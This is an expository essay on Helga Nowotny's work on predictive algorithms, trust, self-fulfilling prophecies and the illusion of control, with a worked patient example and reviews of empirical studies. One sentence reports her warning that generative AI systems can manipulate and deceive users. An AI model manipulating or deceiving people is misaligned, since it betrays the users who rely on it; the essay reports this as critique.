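# Helga Nowotny on trust, the illusion of control and corporate power in predictive AI

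## Who Helga Nowotny is and what her argument draws on

Helga Nowotny is a sociologist of science from Vienna and a former President of the European Research Council, the European Union's funding body for basic research. Since 2020 she has written and lectured about predictive algorithms, which find patterns in past data and use them to estimate what a person or a system will do next. Banks use them to score borrowers, some courts consult them before sentencing, and online shops use them to choose what to recommend. Nowotny argues that people turn to these predictions to gain some control over the future, but lose some of that control when they behave as the algorithms predict. She calls this the paradox of prediction. She also wants democratic institutions to set the terms for using the data and algorithms, most of which are owned by a few large technology companies.

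### Career and earlier subjects

Nowotny took a doctorate in law at the University of Vienna and a PhD in sociology at Columbia University. According to the NOMIS Foundation's profile *Helga Nowotny*, she held posts in cities including Cambridge, Bielefeld, Paris and Berlin, and a chair at the University of Vienna, before moving to ETH Zurich, where she is now professor emerita. She was a founding member of the European Research Council in 2007 and its president from 2010 to 2013, according to her website. She also chairs the scientific advisory board of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, which studies systems that are hard to predict because they have many interacting parts.

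Her field at Vienna and Zurich was science and technology studies (STS), which examines how scientists work in practice and how societies take up technologies, pay for them and change them through use. *In AI We Trust* (Nowotny, 2021) draws on this work for two general findings: societies adopt technologies selectively, with unequal benefits, and technology never brings about social change by itself, as an outside force. Anyone trained in STS will distrust claims that a technology is unprecedented or unstoppable.

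Two older interests brought her to AI. The first was social time, the way people in a society experience and organise past, present and future. In *Eigenzeit* (1989; roughly "a time of one's own") she argued that innovation was dissolving the line between present and future. People had so many new options that they had to deal immediately with much that had once seemed far off, and she called the result an extended present. She returned to the subject in 2017, when phones and laptops had made physically distant people digitally close. Predictive algorithms extend the present further, because people use their estimates of next year to make decisions today.

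The second interest was uncertainty. In *The Cunning of Uncertainty* (2015) she advised readers to embrace it. Prediction brings the two interests together, and in the 2021 book she describes it as the entry point she had been looking for, which let her connect scientific inquiry with personal experience. Having defended uncertainty at book length, she may be inclined to be hard on tools that promise to reduce it, but she grants that algorithmic predictions can help people cope with uncertainty and can, at least partly, give them back some control.

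### The texts on AI

Nowotny has restated and extended her argument many times, and the technology changed considerably along the way. These are the main texts in order.

- February 2020: a lecture in Uppsala shows the argument as it stood before the pandemic and before ChatGPT.
- September 2021: *In AI We Trust* is the full statement. She wrote most of it before COVID-19 and then used the pandemic as a case in which people had the prediction and failed to prepare.
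- 2023: the German edition, Nowotny, in *Die KI sei mit euch* ("May AI be with you"), has a new preface on GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in March of that year.
- 2023: in a report for the Flemish academy of sciences and arts in Brussels, Nowotny (2023), in *AI as an Agent of Change*, compares AI with the printing press and calls for AI to become a public good.
- 2024: two papers take up the illusion of control. She worked on "AI and the illusion of control" during a residency in March 2024, and her abstract on the IEA de Paris page *Helga Nowotny* ends by asking whether control is passing to Big Tech, the few large companies that dominate the field. "The illusion of control: Living with digital others" shares its title with a Zurich keynote of October 2023, in which Nowotny (2023), in *The Illusion of Control*, asked what machines that communicate like humans do to language and to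 the sense of self.
- October 2025: Nowotny (2025), in *Bringing back friction*, defends disagreement and slow deliberation against automated decisions.
- 2025: *Zukunft braucht Weisheit* ("The future needs wisdom") sets the argument in a much longer history. Her lecture on it for IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, ran from the Epic of Gilgamesh to the immortality fantasies of Silicon Valley executives.
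- 2026: her lectures turn towards AI in research. Nowotny, in *Invited Lectures*, lists a talk at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meeting in June on the use of AI in science, and an online session in February on openness in AI, which she moderated.

The title of the 2025 book comes from a haiku Nowotny wrote after a conference on the future of AI. The organisers had a program write a haiku for each discussion group. Nowotny disliked her group's and wrote her own on the flight home, ending it with the line "future needs wisdom". She first used the line as a chapter title in 2021.

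The 2021 book remains the text to read for the core of her argument. She states the paradox of prediction in identical words in the Flemish report and again in the friction essay. Her additions after 2021 concern generative AI, corporate power and the conduct of science.

### Predictive algorithms and generative AI

In the Flemish report, Nowotny attributes the recent acceleration of AI to the combination of a very large and growing stock of data, neural networks that learn from it, and the computing power to run them. A lender's risk score, for example, combines all three.

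The data are records of past borrowers. Each record contains a list of facts x, such as income and missed payments, and a known outcome y, which is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. The learning algorithm starts with a formula f(x) that uses adjustable weights to turn any such list into a number between 0 and 1. It runs the formula on the records, measures how far each result is from the true outcome, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total error, and repeats this many times. In a neural network, the formula consists of layers of simple connected units and can have billions of weights. Computing power therefore limits how many records and weights the lender can use.

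The lender enters a new applicant's details into the finished formula and gets, say, 0.12. If the formula is well calibrated, about 12 in 100 applicants with that score will default. The score is based on other people's records, so it doesn't explain why this applicant might default, and it will be misleading if next year's economy differs from the one in the records. In the friction essay, Nowotny likewise reminds readers that algorithmic predictions rest on past data and probabilities.

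Online platforms have far richer data than a lender has in its files. Nowotny explains in the Flemish report that they extrapolate from the digital traces a person leaves and combine these with information about everyone that person has dealt with. With enough data, they can identify even people who stay off social media.

She uses the term "prediction" broadly. The 2021 book covers weather forecasts, disease risks read from DNA, the targeting of voters, automated trading, police profiling, court sentencing and simulation models of epidemics, which researchers build from equations about how a disease spreads. The paradox of prediction depends on cases where a person who hears a forecast about herself may well change her behaviour, as may the officials who deal with her. But a good part of her list consists of cases where the forecast does not affect the outcome, such as the path of a storm.

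Generative AI, which produces text or images, became her subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the German preface, Nowotny explains that a large language model estimates how likely one word is to follow another. More exactly, the model computes a probability for each possible next word given all the words so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of writing, then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for better answers. Nowotny describes the result as a simulation of human conversation.

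Generative systems also work by prediction, but they predict the next word. A risk score is a statement about a person that a bank or a judge can act on, while a chatbot's next word makes no forecast about the user. Nowotny's 2021 argument was about people who come to believe a forecast of their own behaviour, so it does not apply to chatbots without further steps. In the preface, she writes that people readily credit a fluent machine with thoughts and intentions, and that companies exploit this by having it say "I" and speak with feeling. Her later friction essay warns that such systems can manipulate and deceive. Her concern has widened from control over the future to control over the machines and the firms that own them.

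Nowotny's technical descriptions are loose in places. In the preface, written in the spring of 2023, she counts the image generators Midjourney and Dall·E among the large language models and calls Microsoft the owner of OpenAI, when it was a major investor. She also writes that generative systems cannot think, understand or reason with abstract concepts, but adds "not yet", a qualification that has held up better than the claim itself. Her summary of a 2026 symposium session, in *Science Integrity in the Age of AI*, describes mathematics as a discipline fully exposed to the impact of AI.

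### What kind of evidence she offers

Much of the argument rests on historical comparison. In the Flemish report, Nowotny starts from the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein's study of the printing press and asks which of its effects AI repeats. Such comparisons are a good check on exaggeration. Chinese printers used woodblocks in the 9th century and Korean printers had movable metal type well before Gutenberg, so the machine alone cannot explain what happened in Europe, and Nowotny draws the same conclusion about AI. Comparisons are a weaker guide to what comes next, because one precedent cannot show which of its features will recur. She concedes that similarities which look obvious at first tend to become ambivalent on closer inspection. In *Das Dilemma mit der Zukunft*, a review of the German edition, Mager (2023) observes that this historical approach repeatedly evokes parallels with the history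 of religion and culture.

Nowotny takes concepts from sociology and philosophy, such as the self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that comes true because people believe it and act on it. She also uses the concept of agency, which she defines in the Flemish report as the ability to interact actively with one's environment. Researchers can use such concepts to decide what to look for, but not to determine how often it happens.

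She relies mostly on other people's studies for facts about behaviour, and she reports them briefly. In the Flemish report, a passage on Facebook's algorithms and political polarisation cites published research but dates the US presidential election it studied to 2022 instead of 2020. The error is small, but it is a reason to check the original study before relying on her summary.

Nowotny also draws on what she saw herself. As President of the European Research Council, she attended meetings of the World Economic Forum, where technology executives mixed with academics. She also went to public events such as the Nobel Week Dialogue in Gothenburg in 2015 and the Falling Walls Circle in Berlin in 2018. She found speakers eager to show they knew the risks, but she often could not tell sincere concern from a company's attempt to claim ownership of ethics. She calls these conversations "scattered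 and inconclusive", which seems right. They are decent evidence of how people who build and fund AI talk about it in public, but much weaker evidence about the people it is used on, such as bank customers who are given a credit score.

Her regular visits to Singapore gave her a different view. She found an efficient bureaucracy that relied on digital tools, high trust in government, and more workshops and policy papers about the future than she had seen anywhere else. Singaporeans may accept digital administration because they already trusted the state, or they may trust the state partly because the administration works, and a visitor cannot tell which.

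Nowotny co-leads two empirical research projects. The Socioscope collects large-scale data on local initiatives for more sustainable food, and the other project maps the evolution of AI as a field of research. Neither measures whether people believe what an algorithm predicts about them, or what they do next. None of the material her argument draws on is an experiment, survey or dataset of her own on trust in AI.

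An essayist can do without such data, and the paradox of prediction would be worth stating even if nobody had counted a case of it. But several of Nowotny's claims are empirical. She writes in the 2021 book that people are ready to follow blindly what algorithms predict about their purchases and even their moods, and that a bad forecast relieves them because at least they know what is coming. To find out how many people react this way, and to which predictions, a researcher would have to show a forecast to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups did. Nobody in the book has done this, which is easy to miss because Nowotny nearly always writes "we".

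The pandemic, her most detailed example, also counts against her argument, because epidemiologists had long warned that one would come and governments were still unprepared. Nowotny recognizes the difficulty, and in the same introduction she asks when people believe predictions and which ones they discard. Answering that takes measurements, which readers have to find in other researchers' work.

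## The argument from history and sociology: why prediction wins trust and feels like control

Nowotny offers an explanation for why people would believe what an algorithm predicts about them, but she has not measured how many do. Her explanation begins with a wish for certainty and ends with people changing how they live because of a forecast. She develops it across several texts, and it is easiest to follow and check using the example of one hypothetical patient.

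### How a probability turns into a verdict

Ruth is a 52-year-old teacher who feels well. Software at her clinic compares her records with those of earlier patients and estimates her risk of developing type 2 diabetes within ten years at 30%. If the score is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people with this score will develop the disease in that time, but nobody can tell Ruth whether she will be one of them.

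Ruth's father had diabetes, and she has worried about it for years. Nowotny thinks people crave certainty so much that even a bad forecast comes as a relief, so she would expect the 30% figure to calm Ruth. But taken at face value, 30% leaves Ruth roughly where she was before, with an illness that may or may not come. She gets the relief only if she hears "you will have diabetes", so the craving for certainty gives her a motive to misread the number.

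Ruth also receives the score as a message about herself. In the 2021 book, Nowotny asks whether people trust predictive algorithms so easily because a prediction addresses them personally, while they distrust the digital system behind it because it seems impersonal. If she is right, this would explain a common inconsistency. Ruth may resent the companies that trade in health data and still believe the score with her name on it. *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny's overview of the book, adds that older statistics dealt in averages and social groups, whereas predictive algorithms target the individual. That describes how people receive the forecast better than how the software makes it. Ruth's 30% is still an average over people whose records look like hers. More data makes the group narrower, but the percentage would mean nothing without a group.

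Ruth's doctor can't explain why the software arrived at 30% rather than 20%. Nowotny thinks this makes Ruth trust the software more. The mathematics makes the result seem scientifically objective, and even experts can't see inside most of these algorithms, so people conclude that the algorithm has a higher kind of knowledge than their own. Ruth comes to feel that the software knows her better than she does. Nowotny's argument doesn't explain why opacity impresses some people and puts others off. That probably depends a good deal on whether the forecasts they have seen before turned out right.

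By now Ruth is treating the software as something that knows her future, which is roughly what Nowotny means when she writes that people attribute agency to algorithms. Ruth no longer thinks of the prediction as a probability. In *Helga Nowotny in Conversation with Elena Esposito* (Nowotny and Esposito, 2022), Nowotny says this happens because evolution has not equipped people to deal well with probabilities. Doctors often do not know how to explain one, she says, and the patient goes home shattered. This part of the explanation has little to do with AI, since a patient can misread a percentage just as badly when the doctor has looked it up in a printed table.

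Suppose Ruth then decides there is no point in looking after herself. She stops walking to work, puts on weight, and raises her risk to, say, 40%. Sociologists have long known about this kind of loop. William Thomas held in the 1920s that situations people define as real have real consequences. Robert Merton, one of Nowotny's teachers at Columbia, used the idea in 1948 to explain how a sound bank can fail because its customers hear that it is failing. He called the rumour a self-fulfilling prophecy. Nowotny thinks such prophecies can now take hold on a much larger scale. For example, a single piece of software can score the patients of every clinic in a country.

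Ruth's misreading of the forecast comes true, but the forecast becomes less accurate, because her score was 30% and her risk is now 40%. She can also lose some control over her future without fulfilling any prophecy. If she turns down a headship because she expects to be ill, she loses the job whether or not she falls ill, and most people with her score who made that choice would have done so unnecessarily. Nowotny concentrates on predictions that come true, but this kind of loss supports her larger point at least as well and may be more common.

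### Oracles and the open future

People have asked what will happen to them for as long as there have been records. In her 2021 essay for *The Montréal Review*, Nowotny starts with diviners in ancient China, who held the shoulder blades of sheep or cattle over a fire and read the cracks, and with Apollo's priestess at Delphi. Her comparison of divination with algorithms owes most to Elena Esposito, a sociologist at Bologna and Bielefeld. In a conversation with Nowotny, Esposito describes divination as the technology people used to deal with the future for thousands of years, and says the procedures of algorithms are very close to it. Nowotny takes from her the point that oracles, like algorithms, told individuals about their own destiny.

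Like the supplicant, Ruth gets a personal answer from a specialist who reads signs she cannot. But the comparison leaves out accuracy. A clinic can wait ten years, count how many patients with a 30% score fell ill, and correct the software if the count is far from 30 in 100. Trust in a score that has passed this check is much better founded than trust in cracked bones, and an account of why people trust predictions should allow that some predictions may deserve it.

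Nowotny uses the oracles to support a larger claim about history. She argues that for most of the human past, people believed God, the gods or destiny had already decided what would happen. She draws on the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who dated the change in this belief in Europe to between about 1750 and 1850. Before then, most people expected their children's lives to resemble their own. Revolutions and new machines then made past experience a poor guide, and people began to see the future as something unlike the past that they could partly shape. Nowotny calls this open horizon one of humanity's greatest social inventions, but she does not equate it with progress. She takes seriously the warning of the sociologist Norbert Elias, a refugee from Nazi Germany whom she befriended in Bielefeld, that societies can fall back into barbarism at any time.

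Nowotny fears that predictive algorithms will close this horizon again. When people start to conform to what algorithms foretell, she writes, they risk returning to a deterministic world, in which the future is already set. She worries about what people believe. The score doesn't fix Ruth's future, but if Ruth thinks it does, she will stop trying to change it. Esposito remarks in the conversation that probability means we don't know. A 30% risk therefore leaves the future open, and seems to settle it only when someone treats the risk as a certainty.

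Predictions can lead back to determinism in a second way, which doesn't require the people being predicted to believe them. Noreen Herzfeld, who works on religion and technology at a seminary in Minnesota, makes this the central point of her review of the book: algorithms trained on the past may steer people into a future that repeats it, and shut out alternatives that would serve them better. Nowotny notes that courts, insurers, health systems and unemployment offices already use predictions to sort people. If Ruth's clinic gives its few places on a prevention course to patients who resemble those who benefited before, past results determine who gets help as long as the administrators trust the scores, whether or not Ruth believes hers.

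The historical contrast is too sharp in one respect. In the same *Montréal Review* essay, Nowotny writes that people consulted signs about their destinies "or which decision to take". A king who asks the bones whether to attack thinks he can still stay at home. So divination often served people who had choices to make, as forecasts do now, and they never lived entirely by a belief in fate. This weakens the idea of a return to determinism. But it also suggests that people can ask for advice about a choice and then follow the answer without deciding for themselves, which is the behaviour that worries her.

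### The limits she sets, and the pandemic

Nowotny counts better weather forecasts among the gains from prediction. In the *Montréal Review* essay, she also praises programs that beat the best chess and Go players, recognise patterns better than doctors in some kinds of diagnosis, and predict how proteins fold. She argues that these successes all lie in well-defined, rule-based domains, and that people's perception of algorithms changes when algorithms are used to predict social behaviour. But weather is hardly rule-based in the way that chess is. A better dividing line is whether the thing predicted can react to the prediction, as people can but storms and proteins cannot.

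Nowotny's warning is also conditional. In the book's introduction, she writes that an algorithm's predictive power turns into a self-fulfilling prophecy "if blindly followed". People who follow predictions critically can therefore still gain the partial control that she concedes prediction can restore. These qualifications make her argument more plausible and much less sweeping than some of her sentences about what "we" do.

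COVID-19 is a harder case for Nowotny, because people ignored the forecast. She calls a pandemic a known unknown because experts knew that more would come, but not when or where. She points out that epidemiological models and ordinary statistical reasoning were enough to give the warning without a predictive algorithm. She explains the inaction by a gap between knowing and doing, which remains when people do not want to know or can find reasons to do nothing. She concludes that predictions depend on their context, and that people may disregard them or be lured into following them blindly.

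This refutes any general claim that people want to know the future so badly that they will believe any forecast. It does not refute her account of trust in algorithms, because the warnings came from human experts. Her own argument suggests why this forecast failed to persuade. The warning had no date, so it offered none of the relief of knowing what will happen. It was also addressed to governments and concerned whole populations, whereas Ruth receives a score about herself. Acting on the warning would have been expensive, because governments would have had to pay for stockpiles and spare hospital beds years in advance. The account could be refined to say that people believe forecasts that are personal, definite and cheap to act on, though Nowotny does not put it like this. Unless one can say beforehand which contexts produce trust, an account that appeals to "context" will fit the forecasts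 people obey and the ones they ignore equally well.

Once the virus had spread, researchers used simulation models to plot how infections might rise, fall or flatten. Nowotny reasonably complains that poor data made some of these models useless. But the models also show that a forecast can make itself false by changing behaviour, which her paradox does not obviously account for. If a model projects that hospitals will overflow unless people stay at home, and people then stay at home, the overflow may never come.

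### Does acting on a forecast reduce agency or use it?

Merton called a forecast that makes itself false a suicidal prophecy. Much of public health is an attempt to produce one, as is the advice Ruth's doctor would like her to take. Suppose the clinic gives the same 30% score to 100 people. Twenty despair, as Ruth did, and their risk rises to 40%, so 8 of them fall ill instead of 6. Fifty take the score as a warning, change their diet, exercise more and lower their risk to 20%, so 10 fall ill instead of 15. The other thirty do nothing, and 9 fall ill. The clinic expected 30 cases and sees 27, so it will conclude that its software slightly overestimates risk. It will not see that the forecast caused two cases and prevented five.

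Nowotny defines agency as the ability to interact actively with one's surroundings. By that definition, the fifty have used their agency, and they could hardly have used it so well without the score. Whether the paradox covers them depends on which of her formulations one uses. In the introduction to the book, she writes that predictions "act directly on how we behave in the present", which is true of both the fifty and the twenty. In the *Montréal Review* essay, she defines performativity as AI's power to make people act in the ways it predicts, which is true only of the twenty. Her conclusion about lost agency follows from the narrower statement, but much of the paradox's appeal comes from the broader one, which is hard to deny.

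Nowotny's texts offer one reply, that people lose agency when they forget that humans made the technologies to which they attribute it. The fifty did not forget this and treated the score as a tool, so her warning was never meant for them. This reply saves her argument but narrows it, because the paradox then describes a mistake that only some users make, and somebody has to find out how many. She could make a stronger reply, though she doesn't spell it out. The fifty have reorganised their lives around diabetes because somebody had the data to predict it. Loneliness or a bad marriage may harm some of them more, but they got no score for that. So people can respond freely to every forecast and still let the forecaster decide what they worry about.

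Herzfeld accepts Nowotny's diagnosis but doubts her remedy. Nowotny wants AI research to embrace ambiguity and draw on the wisdom of the humanities, and Herzfeld asks how a program could embrace ambiguity and still be useful. In Ruth's case the answer is fairly simple. Her score is already ambiguous. To stop hiding this, the clinic only has to tell her that of 100 people like her, 30 will fall ill and 70 will not, which makes the score no less useful. This works less well for a court or a bank, which must eventually turn the probability into a yes or a no. Herzfeld also asks whose cultural heritage the programs should embrace. Her complaint that most of them learn only from English text is too strong, but English does dominate, and Nowotny's appeal to "our" heritage does not answer the question.

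Herzfeld agrees with Nowotny that ethics by checklist is futile but finds little in the book to replace it. Nowotny's publisher describes the more hopeful side of the argument as a chance to take back control and turn it into care. That is vague too, but at the clinic it could mean including an appointment with a dietitian in the same letter as the score.

### From individuals to societies

After the release of ChatGPT, Nowotny began to use the phrase "illusion of control" more broadly. At a festival in Rome in April 2023, she linked the pandemic, which had taught people that they controlled less than they thought, to the new chatbots, and asked whether people were losing control over machines or had fallen for an illusion. Her outlook was mixed. She opened her German preface of that spring by remarking that the room for human action was narrowing and widening at the same time, at frightening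 speed. In the announcement of a Paris talk in March 2024, she wrote that generative AI opens fascinating research questions, including how the brain works.

The central idea of this later work comes from Giambattista Vico, an Italian philosopher of the early 18th century, who held that people understand only what they make. In her Zurich keynote of October 2023, Nowotny reversed this idea, observing that humans make more and more of the world and asking what happens if they no longer understand what they make. Another article called *The Illusion of Control*, published in *Global Perspectives* like her own 2024 paper, argues that over the past two centuries European and American societies have moved from exploring a changing world to competently repeating known responses to known challenges, and that they mistake this competence for control. That shift would have begun in the last decades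 of the period when, according to Koselleck, people came to see the future as open. Their confidence that they could shape the future may well have led them to overestimate how much they controlled.

In her Paris abstract for "AI and the illusion of control", Nowotny also asks whether societies "over-delegate". Her examples are command and control systems in autonomous weapons, and AI that companies design and advertise to look intelligent, which then spreads through business, public administration and daily life. Delegation is a more exact word than trust, because an army or a ministry can hand over a decision even if no one there believes a forecast. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) make the term more precise in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* by asking whether people can understand the decisions, challenge them and take the task back.

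This argument differs from the one about Ruth, who lost control by believing a prediction about herself. A society that over-delegates loses control by relying on a system it cannot follow or stop. In both cases, the feeling of control hides the loss. Nowotny's appeal to Vico makes understanding the test of control, which is too strict. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they used it well because they knew from experience what it did and could stop giving it. But aspirin's effects stayed the same over that time. Experience is a poorer guide to systems that companies replace every few months, and stopping them gets harder once an administration has dismissed the staff who used to do the work.

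Nowotny insists that none of this concerns the "existential risk" of a future machine wiping out human agency, a scenario she thinks people invoke to distract from present problems. She gives no argument for that view of their motives, and it fits poorly with her own first example, handing weapons to systems that nobody fully understands. Someone who worries about that shares much of the concern she is dismissing, that people will be unable to stop a machine when they need to.

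Nowotny's remedy in the 2025 essay is friction. As the Complexity Science Hub summarises it, societies need friction to be creative and settle conflicts, just as physical bodies need it to move, but too much causes havoc. For Ruth, friction could be a week between the score and any decision about the headship. Militaries automate missile defence because it has only seconds to respond. The disagreement and delay that Nowotny wants would therefore have to come earlier, when a government decides whether to install the system and who can switch it off.

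## What experiments, surveys and deployed systems show about her claims

Psychologists, survey researchers and computer scientists have measured parts of what Nowotny describes. Their evidence, none of which she gathered herself, bears on three of her claims: that people readily trust algorithmic predictions, that personal predictions persuade people as divination does and make them feel in control, and that predictions are self-fulfilling.

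### Do people trust algorithmic predictions?

Psychologists long gave conflicting answers about whether people trust algorithms, partly because they asked different questions. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) measured how far people move towards advice. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, read an estimate of 163 pounds attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and guessed again. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it, the average was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for people. At those averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. The gap was similar when 215 people forecast chart positions for pop songs, and when 286 people guessed how attractive one stranger would find another. The team also asked 119 researchers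 to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average they expected participants to give more weight to advice from people.

People leaned towards the algorithm, but they moved less than halfway from their own estimates towards its advice. That advice was almost exactly right (the true weight was 164 pounds), so they would have done better to trust it more. The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was a participant's own estimate. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

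In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested how people respond after watching an algorithm make mistakes. Across five studies, about 2,400 people chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, usually their own. In three of the studies, they forecast how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. The model was more accurate in every study, and the humans' errors in the student task were 15–29% larger. But people who had seen the model's results beforehand were less likely to bet on it, while seeing a human's errors put people off the human much less. Of the 741 people who saw both perform, 610 saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

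The two results are compatible. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than the human. People start out fairly trusting and lose trust when they see errors. A weather app's users see its errors every week, but Ruth, the teacher with a 30% risk of diabetes, waits ten years and sees one outcome, from which she can't judge whether 30% was right. Nowotny's account should therefore apply best to long-range forecasts about a single life, though neither team gave people a forecast about themselves. The technology was also primitive by today's standards, since the "algorithm" in the 2019 weight experiment only averaged other people's guesses.

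*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. *Why our minds sometimes say no* (MIT Sloan, 2025) uses skin cancer as an example. Patients often want a doctor even when the AI is more accurate, because they think their own circumstances matter. These findings fit poorly with Nowotny's suggestion that people trust a prediction because it addresses them personally. They don't refute it, because the studies compared AI with a human alternative, and a patient could prefer to talk to a doctor and still believe the software's prediction.

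*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled data from 76,142 participants and found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which had nearly disappeared in the most recent years. The two reviews reached opposite results on robots, which made people warmer towards AI in the first and cooler in the second. I'd be wary of the finer breakdowns in either.

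For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and January 2025. Their *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones. Newer surveys show a similar divide. Diego-Rosell's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (2026), written for Gallup, reports that optimism outweighs concern across 37 countries, but trust varies widely and Western countries are especially worried. In *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), Ipsos found that attitudes in 32 countries had changed little since a jump between its 2022 and 2023 surveys.

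In the 47-country survey, 66% said they used AI regularly, so at least one respondent in five uses it regularly without being willing to trust it. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% also rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. People may skip the check because they are in a hurry, whatever they believe about AI, so these figures support Nowotny's later argument about over-delegation more than her account of belief. The figures are also self-reported, and the questions covered AI in general, generative AI, or AI in healthcare and hiring, but not whether respondents would believe a forecast of their own future. The consultancy KPMG helped pay for the survey, though the university team ran it independently.

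### Is a personal prediction like a horoscope, and does it feel like control?

An experiment at MIT comes close to testing Nowotny's comparison of algorithms with oracles. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people complete sham astrology and personality assessments and play an investment game. Each participant then read made-up predictions about their own investing, supposedly from astrology, personality psychology and AI. Half the participants got favorable predictions and half got unfavorable ones, and they rated the predictions on a seven-point scale.

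People who believed the horoscope tended to believe the AI too. With other traits held constant, each extra point in a participant's rating of astrology went with a 0.31-point higher rating of AI. Belief in the paranormal also went with higher ratings for the AI predictions, while an analytic thinking style made no clear difference. Participants still rated astrology 0.66 points less valid than AI. These results are decent support for the resemblance between astrology and AI, but some people rate everything generously, which would produce a correlation even if they thought about the two quite differently.

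The result on bad news goes against Nowotny, who expects even a gloomy forecast to come as a relief. Participants who got one rated it 1.19 points less valid, whatever its source. The published measures cover belief but not relief, so participants may have felt relieved as well as sceptical. Still, someone who discounts bad news is less likely to end up in Ruth's despair. A poor investment forecast is also much easier to face than diabetes.

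Lee and colleagues did not measure how much control people felt either. The classic experiments on that are by the psychologist Ellen Langer, who published "The Illusion of Control" in 1975, a title Nowotny later used too. Langer had office workers buy one-dollar lottery tickets, letting some choose their ticket and handing others theirs. When an experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. In another lottery, people who had chosen a ticket, or whose ticket carried familiar symbols, were more reluctant to swap it for one with better odds. Langer concluded that features of games of skill, such as choice and familiarity, make people overestimate their chances in games of luck. Fear of regret may explain part of this, since people would hate to sell a winning ticket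 they had picked themselves.

Langer's office workers did something and wrongly felt that it helped. Ruth only reads a number, and her illusion, on Nowotny's account, is that knowing what is coming gives her control over it. Langer's subjects overestimated their influence, whereas Ruth, in her despair, underestimates hers. Langer could also be sure her subjects were wrong, because nobody controls a lottery draw. Ruth really can lower her risk, so a researcher would have to measure both how much control she feels and how much she has. A first test would be easier with a lottery. Researchers could give some ticket holders a worthless AI forecast and ask all of them how much influence they have over the draw. If the forecast made people report more influence, that would show the illusion Nowotny describes.

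### Do predictions make themselves true?

Computer scientists have given this claim an exact form. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it concerns. Their example is a bank that expects an applicant to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Ordinary training minimises the average error on a fixed population. Here the population changes with the model, so the quantity to minimise, the performative risk, is

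$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for its error on one person's record Z, and E for the average. D(θ) is the population that results when people act on that model's predictions. In ordinary learning it would simply be D.

This example adapts the paper's coin-flip example to the bank, using invented numbers. Suppose 70% of a group of risky borrowers would default if the bank made no predictions, and each percentage point the bank predicts above 50% adds 0.2 points to the default rate. The first model learns from old records and predicts 70%. The bank then charges higher interest, which pushes defaults to 74%. It retrains the model, which now predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. With further retraining, the prediction settles at 75%, where it matches the default rate and retraining changes nothing. Perdomo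 and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. An auditor would find it perfectly calibrated, although five of every 100 borrowers default because of its predictions.

The model with the lowest performative risk is worse for borrowers. It predicts a default rate of about 83% and pushes the actual rate to nearly 77%. The prediction is too high, but a more lopsided outcome is easier to predict, which more than makes up for the error. A bank that cared only about accuracy would gain by pushing people towards the outcome it predicts, which is Nowotny's worry.

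The definition also covers predictions that defeat themselves, such as when a crime forecast brings in police, who deter the crime. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's distinction between effective performativity, in which a model changes behaviour, and Barnesian performativity, in which it makes the world more closely match the model. The paper claims that machine learning systems in use have at least effective performativity.

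In medicine, a model's predictions can help bring about the outcomes they predict, even if no patient believes them. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients. A model predicts that 100 will do well, and 80 of them survive. It predicts that the other 100 will do badly, and 50 of them survive. Counting survivors in the first group and deaths in the second as correct predictions, the model is right for 130 of the 200 patients, or 65%. The hospital then decides that treatment is wasted on patients with poor prospects and withholds it from the next 100 of them. Only 30 survive. If results in the first group stay the same, the model's accuracy rises to 150 out of 200, or 75%, because the 20 additional deaths count as correct predictions.

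van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that this can happen under quite ordinary conditions. Their own example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital reserves it for those with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longer, but fast-growing tumours respond better to it. The model keeps separating long survivors from short ones, while the hospital treats exactly the wrong patients. A rise in accuracy can equally accompany a benefit. If a hospital gives a new and effective treatment only to patients with good prospects, they live longer and the gap widens too. Accuracy after deployment therefore can't show whether a model helps.

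Checking calibration would help in the invented hospital, since a model that predicted 50 survivors when only 30 survived is clearly wrong. But if the hospital responds by retraining the model, the model will predict 30, and the check will no longer reveal a problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer proofs and simulations for a simplified setting, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They do not show how many real patients such models have harmed.

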